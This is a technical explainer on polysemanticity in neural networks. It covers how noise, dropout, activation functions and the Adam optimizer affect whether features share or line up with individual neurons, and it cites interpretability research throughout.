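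The measure can also miss the benign collisions it was meant to detect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained on a toy model stored both features of an antipodal pair along a single learned direction. In one case the direction matched two features almost perfectly, but its unit always responded to one of them and never to the other. Since such a pair takes up only one direction, it adds nothing to the overlap between directions. Every network in the ablation could therefore contain a benign collision without getting a higher score.

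The penalty in the ablation also applied to the weights rather than the activations. The two penalties are equivalent with one-hot inputs and a linear layer, but they differ in a deeper network whose features occur together. The ablation is best read as weak evidence that training choices affect how feature directions overlap. It doesn't test whether L1 puts two features on one neuron.

### Orthogonal starting weights

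Orthogonal initialization sounds as though it should prevent collisions, since no two encodings overlap at the start. But a collision depends on where each encoding has its largest weight, and perpendicular encodings can have it on the same neuron. Take these two:

- Dog: (3, 2, 2)/√17, or about (0.73, 0.49, 0.49)
- Aeroplane: (−4, 3, 3)/√34, or about (−0.69, 0.51, 0.51)

The two features' weight vectors have an inner product of zero, because −12 + 6 + 6 = 0. Both have their largest weight on neuron 1, with opposite signs. Winner-take-all dynamics enlarge those weights and shrink the others, so the inner product becomes negative. Interference stays at zero, and both features end up on neuron 1.

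In a wide layer, the entries of a random orthogonal matrix behave almost like independent random numbers, so the chance of a benign collision between two features should stay close to 1/(2m). Orthogonal initialization removes the interference early in training, but that interference is already weak when the layer is wide. To prevent collisions, the starting weights would have to give each feature its largest weight on a different neuron, which requires knowing the features in advance.

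### Tied weights and a linear hidden layer

Lecomte and colleagues considered tied weights a harmless simplification. They argued that if the network had separate encoding and decoding matrices, the feature benefit would make each feature's two sets of weights reinforce each other. The two sets would end up almost identical, as long as they started small or training included some weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights.

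That argument leaves out the penalty, which applies only to the encoder. A network with separate matrices could halve its encoding weights and double its decoding weights, leaving the output the same and halving the penalty. Weight decay would limit this, but the balance between the forces would still differ from that in the original equations.

Separate encoding and decoding matrices also make it easier for training to undo a collision when features co-occur. In the tied model, an idle neuron has no weight for the aeroplane in either direction, so adding a small weight s brings a gain only of order s². With separate matrices, the penalty removes the encoding weight but may leave a decoding weight r. The gain from a small encoding weight s on that neuron is then about 2qrs, which is linear in s, like the penalty λs. The collision persists only if r is below about λ/(2q) on every idle neuron.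 With λ = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this limit is 0.05, while a typical starting weight in a layer of 256 neurons is about 0.06. Unless weight decay has removed the leftover weights, r will probably exceed the limit on at least one idle neuron, which allows training to undo the collision.

The linear hidden layer matters even more, because a benign collision needs activations of both signs. With a ReLU on the hidden layer, the neuron in the dog and aeroplane example would respond to dogs but output zero for aeroplanes, so the network would have to represent "aeroplane" elsewhere. Features that shared the neuron with the same sign would compete, as in a malign collision, and the neuron would stop representing the weaker one. The sign-based mechanism behind the n²/(4m) count therefore doesn't apply to ReLU layers, the kind in which researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons.

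Sharing can be harmless for other reasons, however. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features might never occur in the same context, in which case a later layer could use the context to tell them apart. Suppose that neuron s responds to both A and B, that neuron c is 1 in the context where only A can occur, and that c is 0 in the context where only B can. A later layer can then compute

A = ReLU(s + c − 1), B = ReLU(s − c).

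Both are correct in every case that can arise, including when neither feature is present. All the activations are positive, so a ReLU layer can do this. We don't yet know whether chance at initialization produces such arrangements, or how often, and finding out would require a separate count.

Another commenter asked for a demonstration of polysemanticity in a layer that has both a nonlinearity and more neurons than features. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues fit that description, with the reservation about their compressed inputs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives another example, in which trained networks represented each feature with a group of neurons, and the groups overlapped even when there were fewer features than neurons. The paper's explanation is that overlapping arrangements greatly outnumber separate ones, so training is more likely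 to end in one of them. Chance plays a part here too, but not through the collision of two largest weights. Lecomte and colleagues note that L1 regularization is uncommon in modern networks and isn't the main source of their privileged bases. They propose looking instead for winner-take-all dynamics caused by activation functions or layer normalization.

### Is a benign collision a kind of superposition?

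The answer depends on which of the definitions of superposition one uses:

| Criterion | Does a layer with n ≤ m and some benign collisions meet it? |
|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | No |
| The matrix of inner products has no inverse | Yes |
| Every feature in a chosen set overlaps another, and one decoder recovers them all | Yes, for the paired features |
| Packing degree above 1 | No |

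*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* uses the first criterion, so its definition excludes these collisions. The third criterion is Prieto and colleagues' definition, which they state for layers with fewer dimensions than features. The fourth uses the measure that Shi and colleagues introduced.

These answers can differ widely. For the layer with 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons, which hold 128 features. Those features meet the overlap and recovery conditions, but the packing degree is only 128/256, or 0.5. With 1,024 neurons, the packing degree falls to about 0.03.

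Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. In an antipodal pair, each feature gets half. In the layer of 256 neurons, the 128 paired features therefore use 64 dimensions and the other 128 features use one each, for a total of 192, so 64 dimensions are unused. In Elhage and colleagues' own models, where features outnumbered neurons, efficient arrangements used every dimension.

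A network can separate an antipodal pair without giving up another feature if the layer has idle neurons, but not if the layer is short of neurons. When there are idle neurons, separating the pair also lowers the error if the two features ever occur together. Someone who examined only the shared neuron could not tell whether the layer had neurons to spare.

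## What do noise and dropout do to the way features share neurons?

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can lock in a chance collision, as an L1 penalty can. Shi and colleagues also list noise alongside sparsity penalties.

The effect of noise depends on where it is added. Noise added to the hidden activations can keep two features on one neuron, while the same amount of noise on the inputs increases the loss from that arrangement. Dropout, which switches neurons off at random, favours codes that represent each feature with many neurons.

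### Noise in the hidden layer

Suppose that, in the autoencoder from the earlier sections, we add an independent random number eₖ with mean zero and variance σ² to the activation of each neuron k. Reading a feature with encoding w then gives its usual value plus an error, w·e. This error has variance σ²‖w‖², so it depends on the length of the encoding but not on how many neurons the encoding uses.

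The tails of the error do depend on that. The excess kurtosis κ = E[eₖ⁴]/σ⁴ − 3 measures how heavy the tails of the noise are compared with a Gaussian's. Noise that is always +σ or −σ has no tails at all, and its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. In the expansion of (w·e)⁴, every term in which some eₖ appears only once averages to zero, which leaves

E[(w·e)⁴] = (3 + κ)σ⁴ Σₖ wₖ⁴ + 3σ⁴ Σₖ≠ₗ wₖ²wₗ² = 3σ⁴‖w‖⁴ + κσ⁴ Σₖ wₖ⁴.

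For an encoding of length 1, the sum Σₖ wₖ⁴ is 1 on a single neuron and 1/m when the weights are spread evenly over m neurons. This gives the following fourth moments, in units of σ⁴:

| Noise | κ | One neuron | Two neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +σ or −σ | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2.98 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.99 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.03 |

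Lecomte and colleagues found that noise with negative excess kurtosis, such as ±σ noise, concentrates each feature on one neuron. When two features land on the same neuron by chance, the noise keeps them there, much as the L1 penalty does.

With perpendicular encodings of length 1, the fourth moment can't affect a loss made of squared errors. When "dog" is present, its output is 1 + w·e, and the expected squared error is σ². The output for an absent feature is ReLU(w·e). If the noise is symmetric, the ReLU halves the expected squared error to σ²/2, however many neurons the encoding uses.

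The shape of the noise starts to matter when the output for an absent feature has a threshold, so that it becomes ReLU(w·e − a) with a above zero. A negative bias creates such a threshold, and so does a negative inner product between the encodings of the present and absent features. With ±σ noise, the expected squared error, in units of σ², is then:

| Threshold a | Encoding on one neuron | Spread over two | Spread over very many |
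|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| σ/2 | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.210 |
| σ | 0 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

When the encoding uses one neuron, the error never exceeds σ, so a threshold of σ blocks it completely. When the encoding uses many neurons, their errors occasionally add up to more than σ.

Other losses can depend on the fourth moment directly. If ℓ(z) is the loss caused by an error z in one reading, then for small symmetric noise

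E[ℓ(z)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ½ℓ″(0)E[z²] + (1/24)ℓ⁗(0)E[z⁴].

±σ noise favours concentrating features when the loss has a positive fourth derivative and spreading them when it is negative. For the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification, the fourth derivative can have either sign. It is −1/8 when the classifier gives both answers equal probability, and it becomes positive once one answer's probability exceeds about 79%. So noise with negative excess kurtosis doesn't concentrate features in every network.

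When the fourth derivative is positive, the noise adds a term −cΣₖ wₖ⁴ to the loss, with c = |κ|σ⁴ℓ⁗(0)/24. If the encoding keeps length 1, each weight changes at the rate

dwₖ/dt = 4c(wₖ² − Σₗ wₗ⁴)wₖ.

The largest weight grows fastest in proportion to its size, so the dynamics are again winner-take-all. But the push is weak. With ±σ noise and a fourth derivative of 1, c is about 0.000008 for σ = 0.1 and 0.005 for σ = 0.5. Growth is especially slow to start in a wide layer, where every squared weight is initially of order 1/m.

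Turning the "aeroplane" encoding by a small angle t towards an idle neuron raises this noise term by about 2ct², while the gain from the turn is about 2qt², where q is again the rate at which the two features co-occur. Noise alone therefore holds the collision in place only if c exceeds q, whereas any L1 penalty was enough. At c = 0.005, two features that co-occur in more than one in 200 of their appearances would separate.

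The ablation in the previous section also replaced uniform noise with heavy-tailed noise in three pairs of otherwise identical configurations. The overlap score rose twice and fell once, by less than 5% each time, well within the variation between seeds.

Hidden noise also has an effect that doesn't depend on its kurtosis. If "dog" and "aeroplane" have separate neurons, noise on the aeroplane neuron causes an error of σ²/2 when only a dog is present. If they share a neuron with opposite signs, the aeroplane reading is about −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero, including the noise. Sharing therefore lowers the loss, even when the layer has enough neurons to keep the features separate. Tilting the two features even slightly away from each other also lowers the loss, so without an L1 penalty they wouldn't stay exactly perpendicular.

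This advantage arises partly because the model has no biases. A slightly negative output bias would suppress the outputs for absent features without any overlap, though the encodings would have to be slightly longer.

### Noise on the inputs

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the inputs of a ReLU autoencoder and trained it to reproduce the clean inputs. Their main finding was that noise alone can make a network's activations sparse, without an activation penalty.

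Earlier analyses had approximated the effect of input noise as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty produces no sparsity, so they worked out what the noise does at the ReLU without that approximation. Let z be the value that enters a neuron's ReLU when the input is clean, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise that reaches it. The noise changes the neuron's output as follows:

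| Clean value z | Average change in output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| −2s (off) | 0.008s | 0.006s² |
| 0 (at the threshold) | 0.40s | 0.50s² |
| +2s (on) | 0.008s | 0.96s² |

They derived three implicit terms in the loss from formulas of this kind. The squared change is much smaller when a neuron is off, so the first term favours keeping neurons off. The average change is largest at the threshold, so the second term favours keeping each neuron well below or well above it.

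The third term comes from pairs of active neurons. All neurons receive the same noisy input, so two neurons with similar incoming weights make similar errors, which can add up in the output. This effect can be reduced if neurons have dissimilar weights, with each neuron specialized for a different part of the data. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour images, and a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. As the noise increased, the neurons' biases became more negative and fewer neurons were active for each image. In networks trained on raw pixels, many neurons became detectors for local edges or spots, like those in the early visual system. The activations stayed sparse after Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise.

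In a small language model with three transformer blocks, strong noise before each feedforward layer likewise reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6%, 18% to 2%, and 30% to 13%, without a significant loss of performance.

Noise doesn't always make a network's activations sparse. One autoencoder kept about half its neurons active despite the noise when it was trained with plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and large batches. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the apparent sparsity came from neurons that never fired, and accuracy on held-out images fell from 82% to about 62%.

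*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) had already reported that ReLU autoencoders become sparser as input noise increases, but gave a different explanation. In its approximation, the noise on average gives the biases of ReLU neurons almost no gradient. The paper therefore attributed the sparsity to the finite number of noise samples used in training, and a network trained with only this sampling term did become sparser. The two explanations are compatible. The approximation treats each ReLU as locally linear, so it misses the cases where noise pushes a neuron across its threshold, which are central to the 2023 derivation.

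Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise could be a different way to remove polysemanticity. Their evidence is the sparsity and the specialized detectors, which they compared with biological ones only by eye. Neither measures how many unrelated features each neuron responds to.

Pressure towards sparse activations favours lining features up with neurons, but by itself it gives no reason to separate features that share a neuron. Suppose that a layer has 200 neurons and 100 features, and that exactly one feature is present in each input. One neuron is active at a time if each feature has its own neuron, and two are active if each feature is spread over two neurons, so the pressure favours the first arrangement. But if each neuron in use holds two features, still only one neuron is active at a time, so separating the features wouldn't make the activations any sparser. Like the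 L1 penalty, the pressure can even keep features on the same neuron.

A better argument for the suggestion is that a neuron picks up more noise when two features share it. If a neuron detects two unrelated features by adding up two perpendicular input patterns, it receives the noise along both. Its noise is then √2 times that of a neuron with one pattern, while the signal from either feature is no stronger. With a signal of 1, a threshold of ½ and σ = 0.25 along each pattern, noise alone switches on the single-feature neuron 2.3% of the time and the shared neuron 7.9% of the time.

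The autoencoder with one-hot inputs shows the same difference. The following table gives the total squared error that noise causes in the dog and aeroplane outputs, in units of σ². These values hold if the noise is symmetric and too small to reverse a reading of 1 or −1.

| Where the noise enters | What is present | Separate neurons | One neuron, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | Dog or aeroplane | 1.5 | 1 |
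| Hidden layer | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs | Dog or aeroplane | 1.5 | 2 |
| Inputs | Neither | 1 | 2 |

Noise added to the hidden layer reaches a shared neuron once, while noise added to the inputs reaches it twice, once through each feature. With input noise, even a benign collision therefore increases the loss, including on the many inputs that contain neither feature. But if there is also an L1 penalty, the barrier it creates can still keep both features on the same neuron.

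Networks with several layers can often avoid most of the effect of hidden noise by scaling up their activations. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise only deeper inside a three-layer network, the weights before that point grew very large, which made the activations so large that the noise hardly affected them. The tied autoencoder can't do this, because its encodings need a length close to 1 for accurate reconstruction. Hidden noise may therefore have a weaker effect on collisions in networks that can rescale their activations.

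### Dropout and redundant codes

Dropout sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability p, with a new random draw at each training step. The usual version, inverted dropout, divides the surviving activations by 1 − p so that each neuron's expected activation stays the same.

*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) illustrates the usual rationale for dropout with a network that reads handwritten digits. If one neuron specializes in vertical lines, a neighbouring neuron may come to depend on it to recognize a 1. Dropout sometimes removes the vertical-line neuron, so other neurons have to learn to detect vertical lines too.

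Copying one feature onto several neurons is different from putting several features on one neuron. A layer with at least nr neurons can keep r copies of each of n features without any polysemanticity. For example, 1,024 neurons have room for four copies of each of 256 features.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout discourages monosemantic codes. They treat each layer as a noisy communication channel. Let C be the amount of information that the layer can carry without dropout, D the fraction of neurons dropped, and N the number of successive dropout layers. A dense code with no redundancy loses a fraction D of its information at every layer, so its effective capacity is about

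C(1 − D)ᴺ.

If the network adds redundancy and corrects errors as it goes along, the capacity is about

C(1 − D),

no matter how many layers there are. With 20% dropout and ten layers, this is the difference between keeping 11% of C and keeping 80%.

The second formula treats each neuron as a channel that sometimes erases its message. If the code never uses the value zero, a zero always means dropout removed the neuron, and any other value arrives intact. Each neuron therefore keeps a fraction 1 − D of its capacity, apart from a small correction that disappears at high numerical precision. Marshall and Kirchner also trained a very deep network to preserve its input under noise. They estimated how much information about the input remained in each layer and found that it didn't decay exponentially, which supports their claim that networks can learn some form of error correction.

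But redundancy doesn't have to involve polysemantic neurons. In their classification, a monosemantic code ties each input to a single neuron, so four copies of a dog neuron would not count as monosemantic, even though each responds only to dogs. Copying is a simple error-correcting code, and it is enough when a layer has plenty of spare capacity. But it uses capacity inefficiently, so a layer that has to carry nearly C(1 − D) would need a better code, perhaps one with mixed neurons.

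Marshall and Kirchner tested for redundancy using the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along perpendicular directions. When a few large eigenvalues account for most of the variation, the layer uses only a small part of its activation space. In an autoencoder trained on images, the eigenvalues fell off roughly as a power law, and higher dropout generally made them fall off faster. With 20% dropout, the exponent was close to −1, as in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. In the middle and later layers, strong dropout also made the eigenvalues fall in steps, which they regard as a characteristic sign of error correction, though they did not identify the error-correcting code.

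The eigenvalues can't show whether individual neurons are mixed, because rotating the activations leaves them unchanged. Take two features with values a and b, and store them in four neurons in one of these ways:

- Copies: (a, a, b, b)/√2
- Mixtures: (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b)/2

Both codes use two perpendicular directions of length 1, so they have the same eigenvalues. Every neuron is monosemantic in the code made of copies, whereas every neuron responds to both features in the code made of mixtures. Faster decay after dropout is good evidence of redundancy, but it fits both codes equally well.

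### Does dropout favour mixed neurons?

Whether dropout favours mixing depends on how the network reads its features back. Start with a layer that has as many neurons as features, perpendicular encodings of length 1, and a linear readout that uses the same encodings. Inverted dropout adds an error dₖ to each activation hₖ. This error has mean zero and variance

p/(1 − p) × hₖ².

A readout with perpendicular directions preserves lengths, so the total squared error over all features equals ‖d‖². Its expected value is

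p/(1 − p) × ‖h‖²,

and rotating the code doesn't change ‖h‖. Under these assumptions, dropout has no preference between monosemantic neurons and thoroughly mixed ones.

This is easy to check in a layer with two neurons and p = ½. If "dog" has its own neuron, its reading is either 0 or 2 instead of 1, so the squared error is always 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. If both neurons survive, the dog reading is 2; if neither does, it is 0. If only one survives, the dog reading is correct, but the aeroplane reading is +1 or −1 instead of 0. The total squared error is again 1 in every case.

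Spare neurons change the result, even with a linear readout. Let uₖ be the sum of the squared weights of all features on neuron k. With perpendicular encodings of length 1, the error summed over all n one-hot inputs is

p/(1 − p) × Σₖ uₖ².

The uₖ always add up to n, so this error is smallest when the features use all neurons equally. With p = ½, 256 features and 1,024 neurons, the error is 256 if each feature uses one neuron and the remaining neurons stay idle. It falls to 64 if each feature is copied to four neurons with weight ½, or if every feature is spread evenly over all 1,024 neurons. Using the idle neurons therefore reduces the error from dropout here, but mixing features within neurons reduces it no more than copying them does.

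Dropout causes an error of p/(1 − p) × x²Σₖ wₖ⁴ in the reading of the feature that is present, where x is that feature's value. This error is much smaller for the fully spread code than for four copies. But in the spread code, dropout also disturbs the readings of the 255 absent features, and this extra error makes the totals for the two codes equal.

With a nonlinear readout, the two codes can have different expected errors. In the example with two neurons, adding a ReLU to the outputs removes the false aeroplane reading when it is negative. The expected total error falls to ¾ for the rotated code but stays at 1 for the monosemantic one.

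The advantage can be much larger in a wide layer. Suppose there are 1,024 features and 1,024 neurons, p is ½, and only "dog" is present. With one neuron per feature, dropout erases the dog feature half the time. In a fully mixed code, where every weight is +1/32 or −1/32, the dog reading is 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The other readings are centered on zero with the same standard deviation, and the largest is typically about 0.1. Before any nonlinearity, the two codes have the same expected squared error. But a readout with a threshold of ½ would miss "dog" half the time with the monosemantic code and almost never with the mixed one.

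This is the strongest case for Marshall and Kirchner's view, and it doesn't require more features than neurons. But the case is weaker when many features are active at once. With 100 active features, the standard deviation of each reading rises to about 0.31, and thresholding often gives the wrong result. The mixed code also needs negative activations, which a ReLU layer can't produce.

Dropout also gives a network less reason to mix features when the layer has spare neurons. With 100 features in 1,000 neurons, each feature can have ten copies, and dropout at p = ½ removes all ten copies of a given feature only once in 1,024 trials on average. The network then gets nearly all of the protection against dropout without mixing features. So dropout can favour polysemantic neurons when the layer has enough neurons for its features but not enough for several copies of each.

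Dropout also favors spreading a feature across neurons, while ±σ noise favors concentrating it. Concentrating a feature increases Σₖ wₖ⁴, which raises the dropout error in the feature's own reading but reduces the fourth moment of the ±σ error. In the tied autoencoder with one-hot inputs and no activation penalty, dropout would therefore make a benign collision unstable if there were idle neurons, because either feature could reduce its error by spreading onto them. The original neuron might still be polysemantic, since each feature could keep some of its weight there.

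*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained with and without dropout that perform almost equally well. A method that matched output neurons to their classes using only geometric relationships was right 100% of the time with dropout and 38% without it. The paper suggests that dropout forces output neurons for similar classes to draw on overlapping features, which gives each class a distinctive position relative to the others. Input neurons' positions in the image, however, were easier to decode after standard training. These results show that dropout can reorganize a network without much change in accuracy, but they don't measure the selectivity of hidden neurons.

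In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) studied language models already trained for medical use. For each question, they switched off more and more of a layer's most active neurons until the model's answer changed in meaning. They expected answers to questions within the model's specialty to survive more deletions, and a detector based on this tolerance identified questions from outside the specialty better than their baseline methods did. They assumed the link between polysemanticity and redundancy from the 2024 coding paper and did not test it. An answer could survive either because the model has several monosemantic copies of the relevant features or because it spreads those features over mixed neurons.

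## Why might features with room to be separate still not line up with neurons?

Chance and noise can put two features on one neuron, but a layer can have mixed neurons without any such collision. Take the earlier case of two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, with "dog" along (1, 1)/√2 and "aeroplane" along (−1, 1)/√2. If the features have values x₁ and x₂, the activations are

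h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features, yet the layer loses no information, because (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals x₁ and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 equals x₂ for every input. In this rotated code, turning the activation vectors back by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. Lawrence Chan points out in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that no rotation can do this for features in superposition.

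In a layer of m neurons, a random rotation gives every feature a weight of about 1/√m on every neuron. Three things could favour the neurons' own axes instead: activation functions that act on each neuron separately, penalties on activations, and optimizers that rescale each weight separately.

### Activation functions and penalties

A ReLU on the two neurons damages the rotated code, but only for some inputs. The table reads "dog" as √2h₁ and "aeroplane" as √2(h₂ − h₁), using the activations after the ReLU:

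| Present (value 1) | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Dog and aeroplane readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 |
| Aeroplane | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 0 and 1 |
| Both | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 0 and 2 |

The code still works when only one feature is present. When both are present, the activations are the same as for an aeroplane feature of value 2, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. Features that lie along the axes don't have this problem.

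But a network can also keep the rotated code and avoid the error by adding a bias of 1/√2 to the first neuron. If feature values stay between 0 and 1, that neuron's input then never falls below zero, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the next layer can subtract the bias.

An L1 penalty favours separate neurons when features appear alone, as in the toy model, but not when they appear together. Without a ReLU or bias, the rotated code has a total absolute activation of 1.41 in both cases, while separate neurons have 1 for a single feature and 2 for both. The penalty therefore favours separate neurons overall if both features appear in fewer than about 41% of the inputs that contain at least one of them, which should be true of nearly any two unrelated features.

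Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether activation functions attract representations to their own axes. One autoencoder, trained on images of handwritten digits, had 24 neurons in its middle layer. Bird applied tanh (an S-shaped function) along 48 directions other than the neurons' own axes. Training used gradient descent with momentum, random normal starting weights and no regularization, so that nothing else would favour particular axes. Bird then swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it.

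After training, the vectors clustered around the directions along which tanh acted, not around the neurons' axes. They did not cluster this way before training. This is good evidence that the activation function caused the clustering, at least in small autoencoders. It is weaker evidence about polysemanticity, because a cluster along one axis could contain inputs with several unrelated features. Bird found neurons specific to human-interpretable categories in some of the networks, but notes that the overall clustering only suggests that such neurons exist.

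A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), lists optimizers and the connections between neurons as further possible causes of alignment, but isolates only the effect of the activation function. The effect of optimizers is easiest to work out in a layer with no activation function.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Take a linear hidden layer h = Wx followed by an output y = Vh. A rotation R of the hidden layer, undone in the next weights, turns W into RW and V into VRᵀ without changing the output. The gradient for W turns by the same rotation, from G to RG. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η from the rotated weights therefore gives

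RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG),

which is the rotated version of the original step. The same holds for V and for every later step, so the two runs always compute the same function, and their hidden activations differ only by R.

If the starting weights W are independent normal random numbers with equal variance, the rotated weights RW are as likely a starting point as W. Every final code is then as likely as any rotation of it. Gradient descent may well learn perpendicular feature directions, but it has no tendency to align them with the neurons' axes. Momentum doesn't change this, since it only adds up past gradients.

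Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, instead divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the gradient's square. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, η, regardless of the gradient's size. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (η, 0), but the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees gives a step of (η, η), which is 41% longer. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) attributes this difference to the squaring, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

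Singh proves that several other optimizers, including RMSProp and Lion, also depend on the axes. Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole weight matrices, do not, and neither does a version of Adam with a single scale shared by all weights.

Singh also trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in a pair computed the same function at the start, but with differently rotated weights inside each attention head. With Adam, the gap between their outputs after one step was four orders of magnitude larger than in control pairs, which differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the matrices that determine what each head attends to differed by 56% on a measure that ignores rotations. With ordinary gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. So the axes Adam uses affect what a network learns, as well as where it stores what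 it learns.

None of this shows that Adam moves features towards neurons. Its first step may move them away. For example, a gradient of (0.8, 0.2) points mostly along one neuron, but Adam turns it into a step of (η, η), where η is the learning rate, which changes both neurons equally. Experiments are needed to find out whether features line up with neurons over a whole training run.

### Outliers in the residual stream

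The main evidence about Adam comes from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads it and adds to it through learned matrices, and no activation function acts directly on its coordinates, so its axes should have no special meaning. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

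In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some residual coordinates take unusually large values in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had absolute values above 6. They also measured kurtosis across the coordinates, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If each feature has a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. The measured excess kurtosis was far higher, and it fell almost exactly to zero when they rotated the activations at random.

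They then tested two other explanations. LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector between layers, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. The tails were at least as heavy with a version that treats all directions alike. Limited numerical precision could also favour the axes, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

A further experiment placed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. When every layer used the same rotation, the residual stream had no heavy tails, but the rotated vectors that the layers worked with did. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly disappeared from those vectors as well. Both models performed as well as the original, so the model doesn't need the outliers. The outliers seem to arise only when many layers share the same axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed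 them to the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes.

Later experiments changed the optimizer directly. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of data. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-2 models, though their SGD model performed worse than their Adam model. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Muon on a trillion tokens of text. The table gives excess kurtosis, so the figures for Kaul and colleagues are 3 lower than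 the ones they reported.

| Experiment | Optimizer | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | Adam | Over 100 |
| Caples and Neuhaus | SGD with momentum | About 0 |
| Kaul and colleagues | Adam | 137 |
| Kaul and colleagues | RMSProp | 67 |
| Kaul and colleagues | SGD | About 0 |
| Park and colleagues | Muon, with two other changes | 0.04 |

Park and colleagues report a figure of 1,818.56 for standard models. They also changed the normalization and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so Muon may not be solely responsible for the improvement. Kaul and colleagues tested the mechanism more cleanly with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages. It removed the outliers without making the model worse. The outliers therefore seem to come from Adam rescaling along the same axes in which the network stores its weights, not from rescaling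 in general.

In practice, Muon may not remove every preference for the axes, since developers typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). The choice of optimizer seems to matter less after pretraining. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

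There is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, but outliers don't show that features are aligned with neurons. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates represent no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates, one of which is always about 20 times the typical size of the others. The excess kurtosis is then about 81, even if the layer spreads every meaningful feature over the other 999 at random. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates, but they leave a proper test to future work.

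The experiments also provide little evidence about the hidden neurons inside each layer, where researchers usually look for polysemanticity. Those neurons have an activation function, so their axes are special under any optimizer. We would need to compare how many features each hidden neuron represents in models trained to the same loss with Adam and with SGD.

### Different solutions with the same loss

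Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when the activation function and the optimizer both depend on the neurons' axes. Jermyn and colleagues saw this in networks with twice as many neurons as features, which they trained with LAMB, a variant of Adam that also rescales each weight's update separately.

The main task was to recover the 512 feature values after a fixed random matrix had compressed them into 64 numbers. To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone at full strength. They then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its positive activations over all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

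The networks all reached the same loss, but those trained with high learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons than those trained with low rates, whose neurons were mostly polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

Jermyn and colleagues lean towards thinking that these are separate local minima. If a path of equal loss connected them, they would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off, but in this experiment the neurons mostly did not. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons did keep rising, probably because the network was still learning the rarest features.

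Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, whereas polysemantic ones had positive biases. The compression makes every active feature look a little like many others. A negative bias stops these weak false signals from activating a neuron, so it responds only when its own feature is fairly strong. A positive bias keeps a neuron's input above zero, where the ReLU has no effect, as in the rotated dog and aeroplane code.

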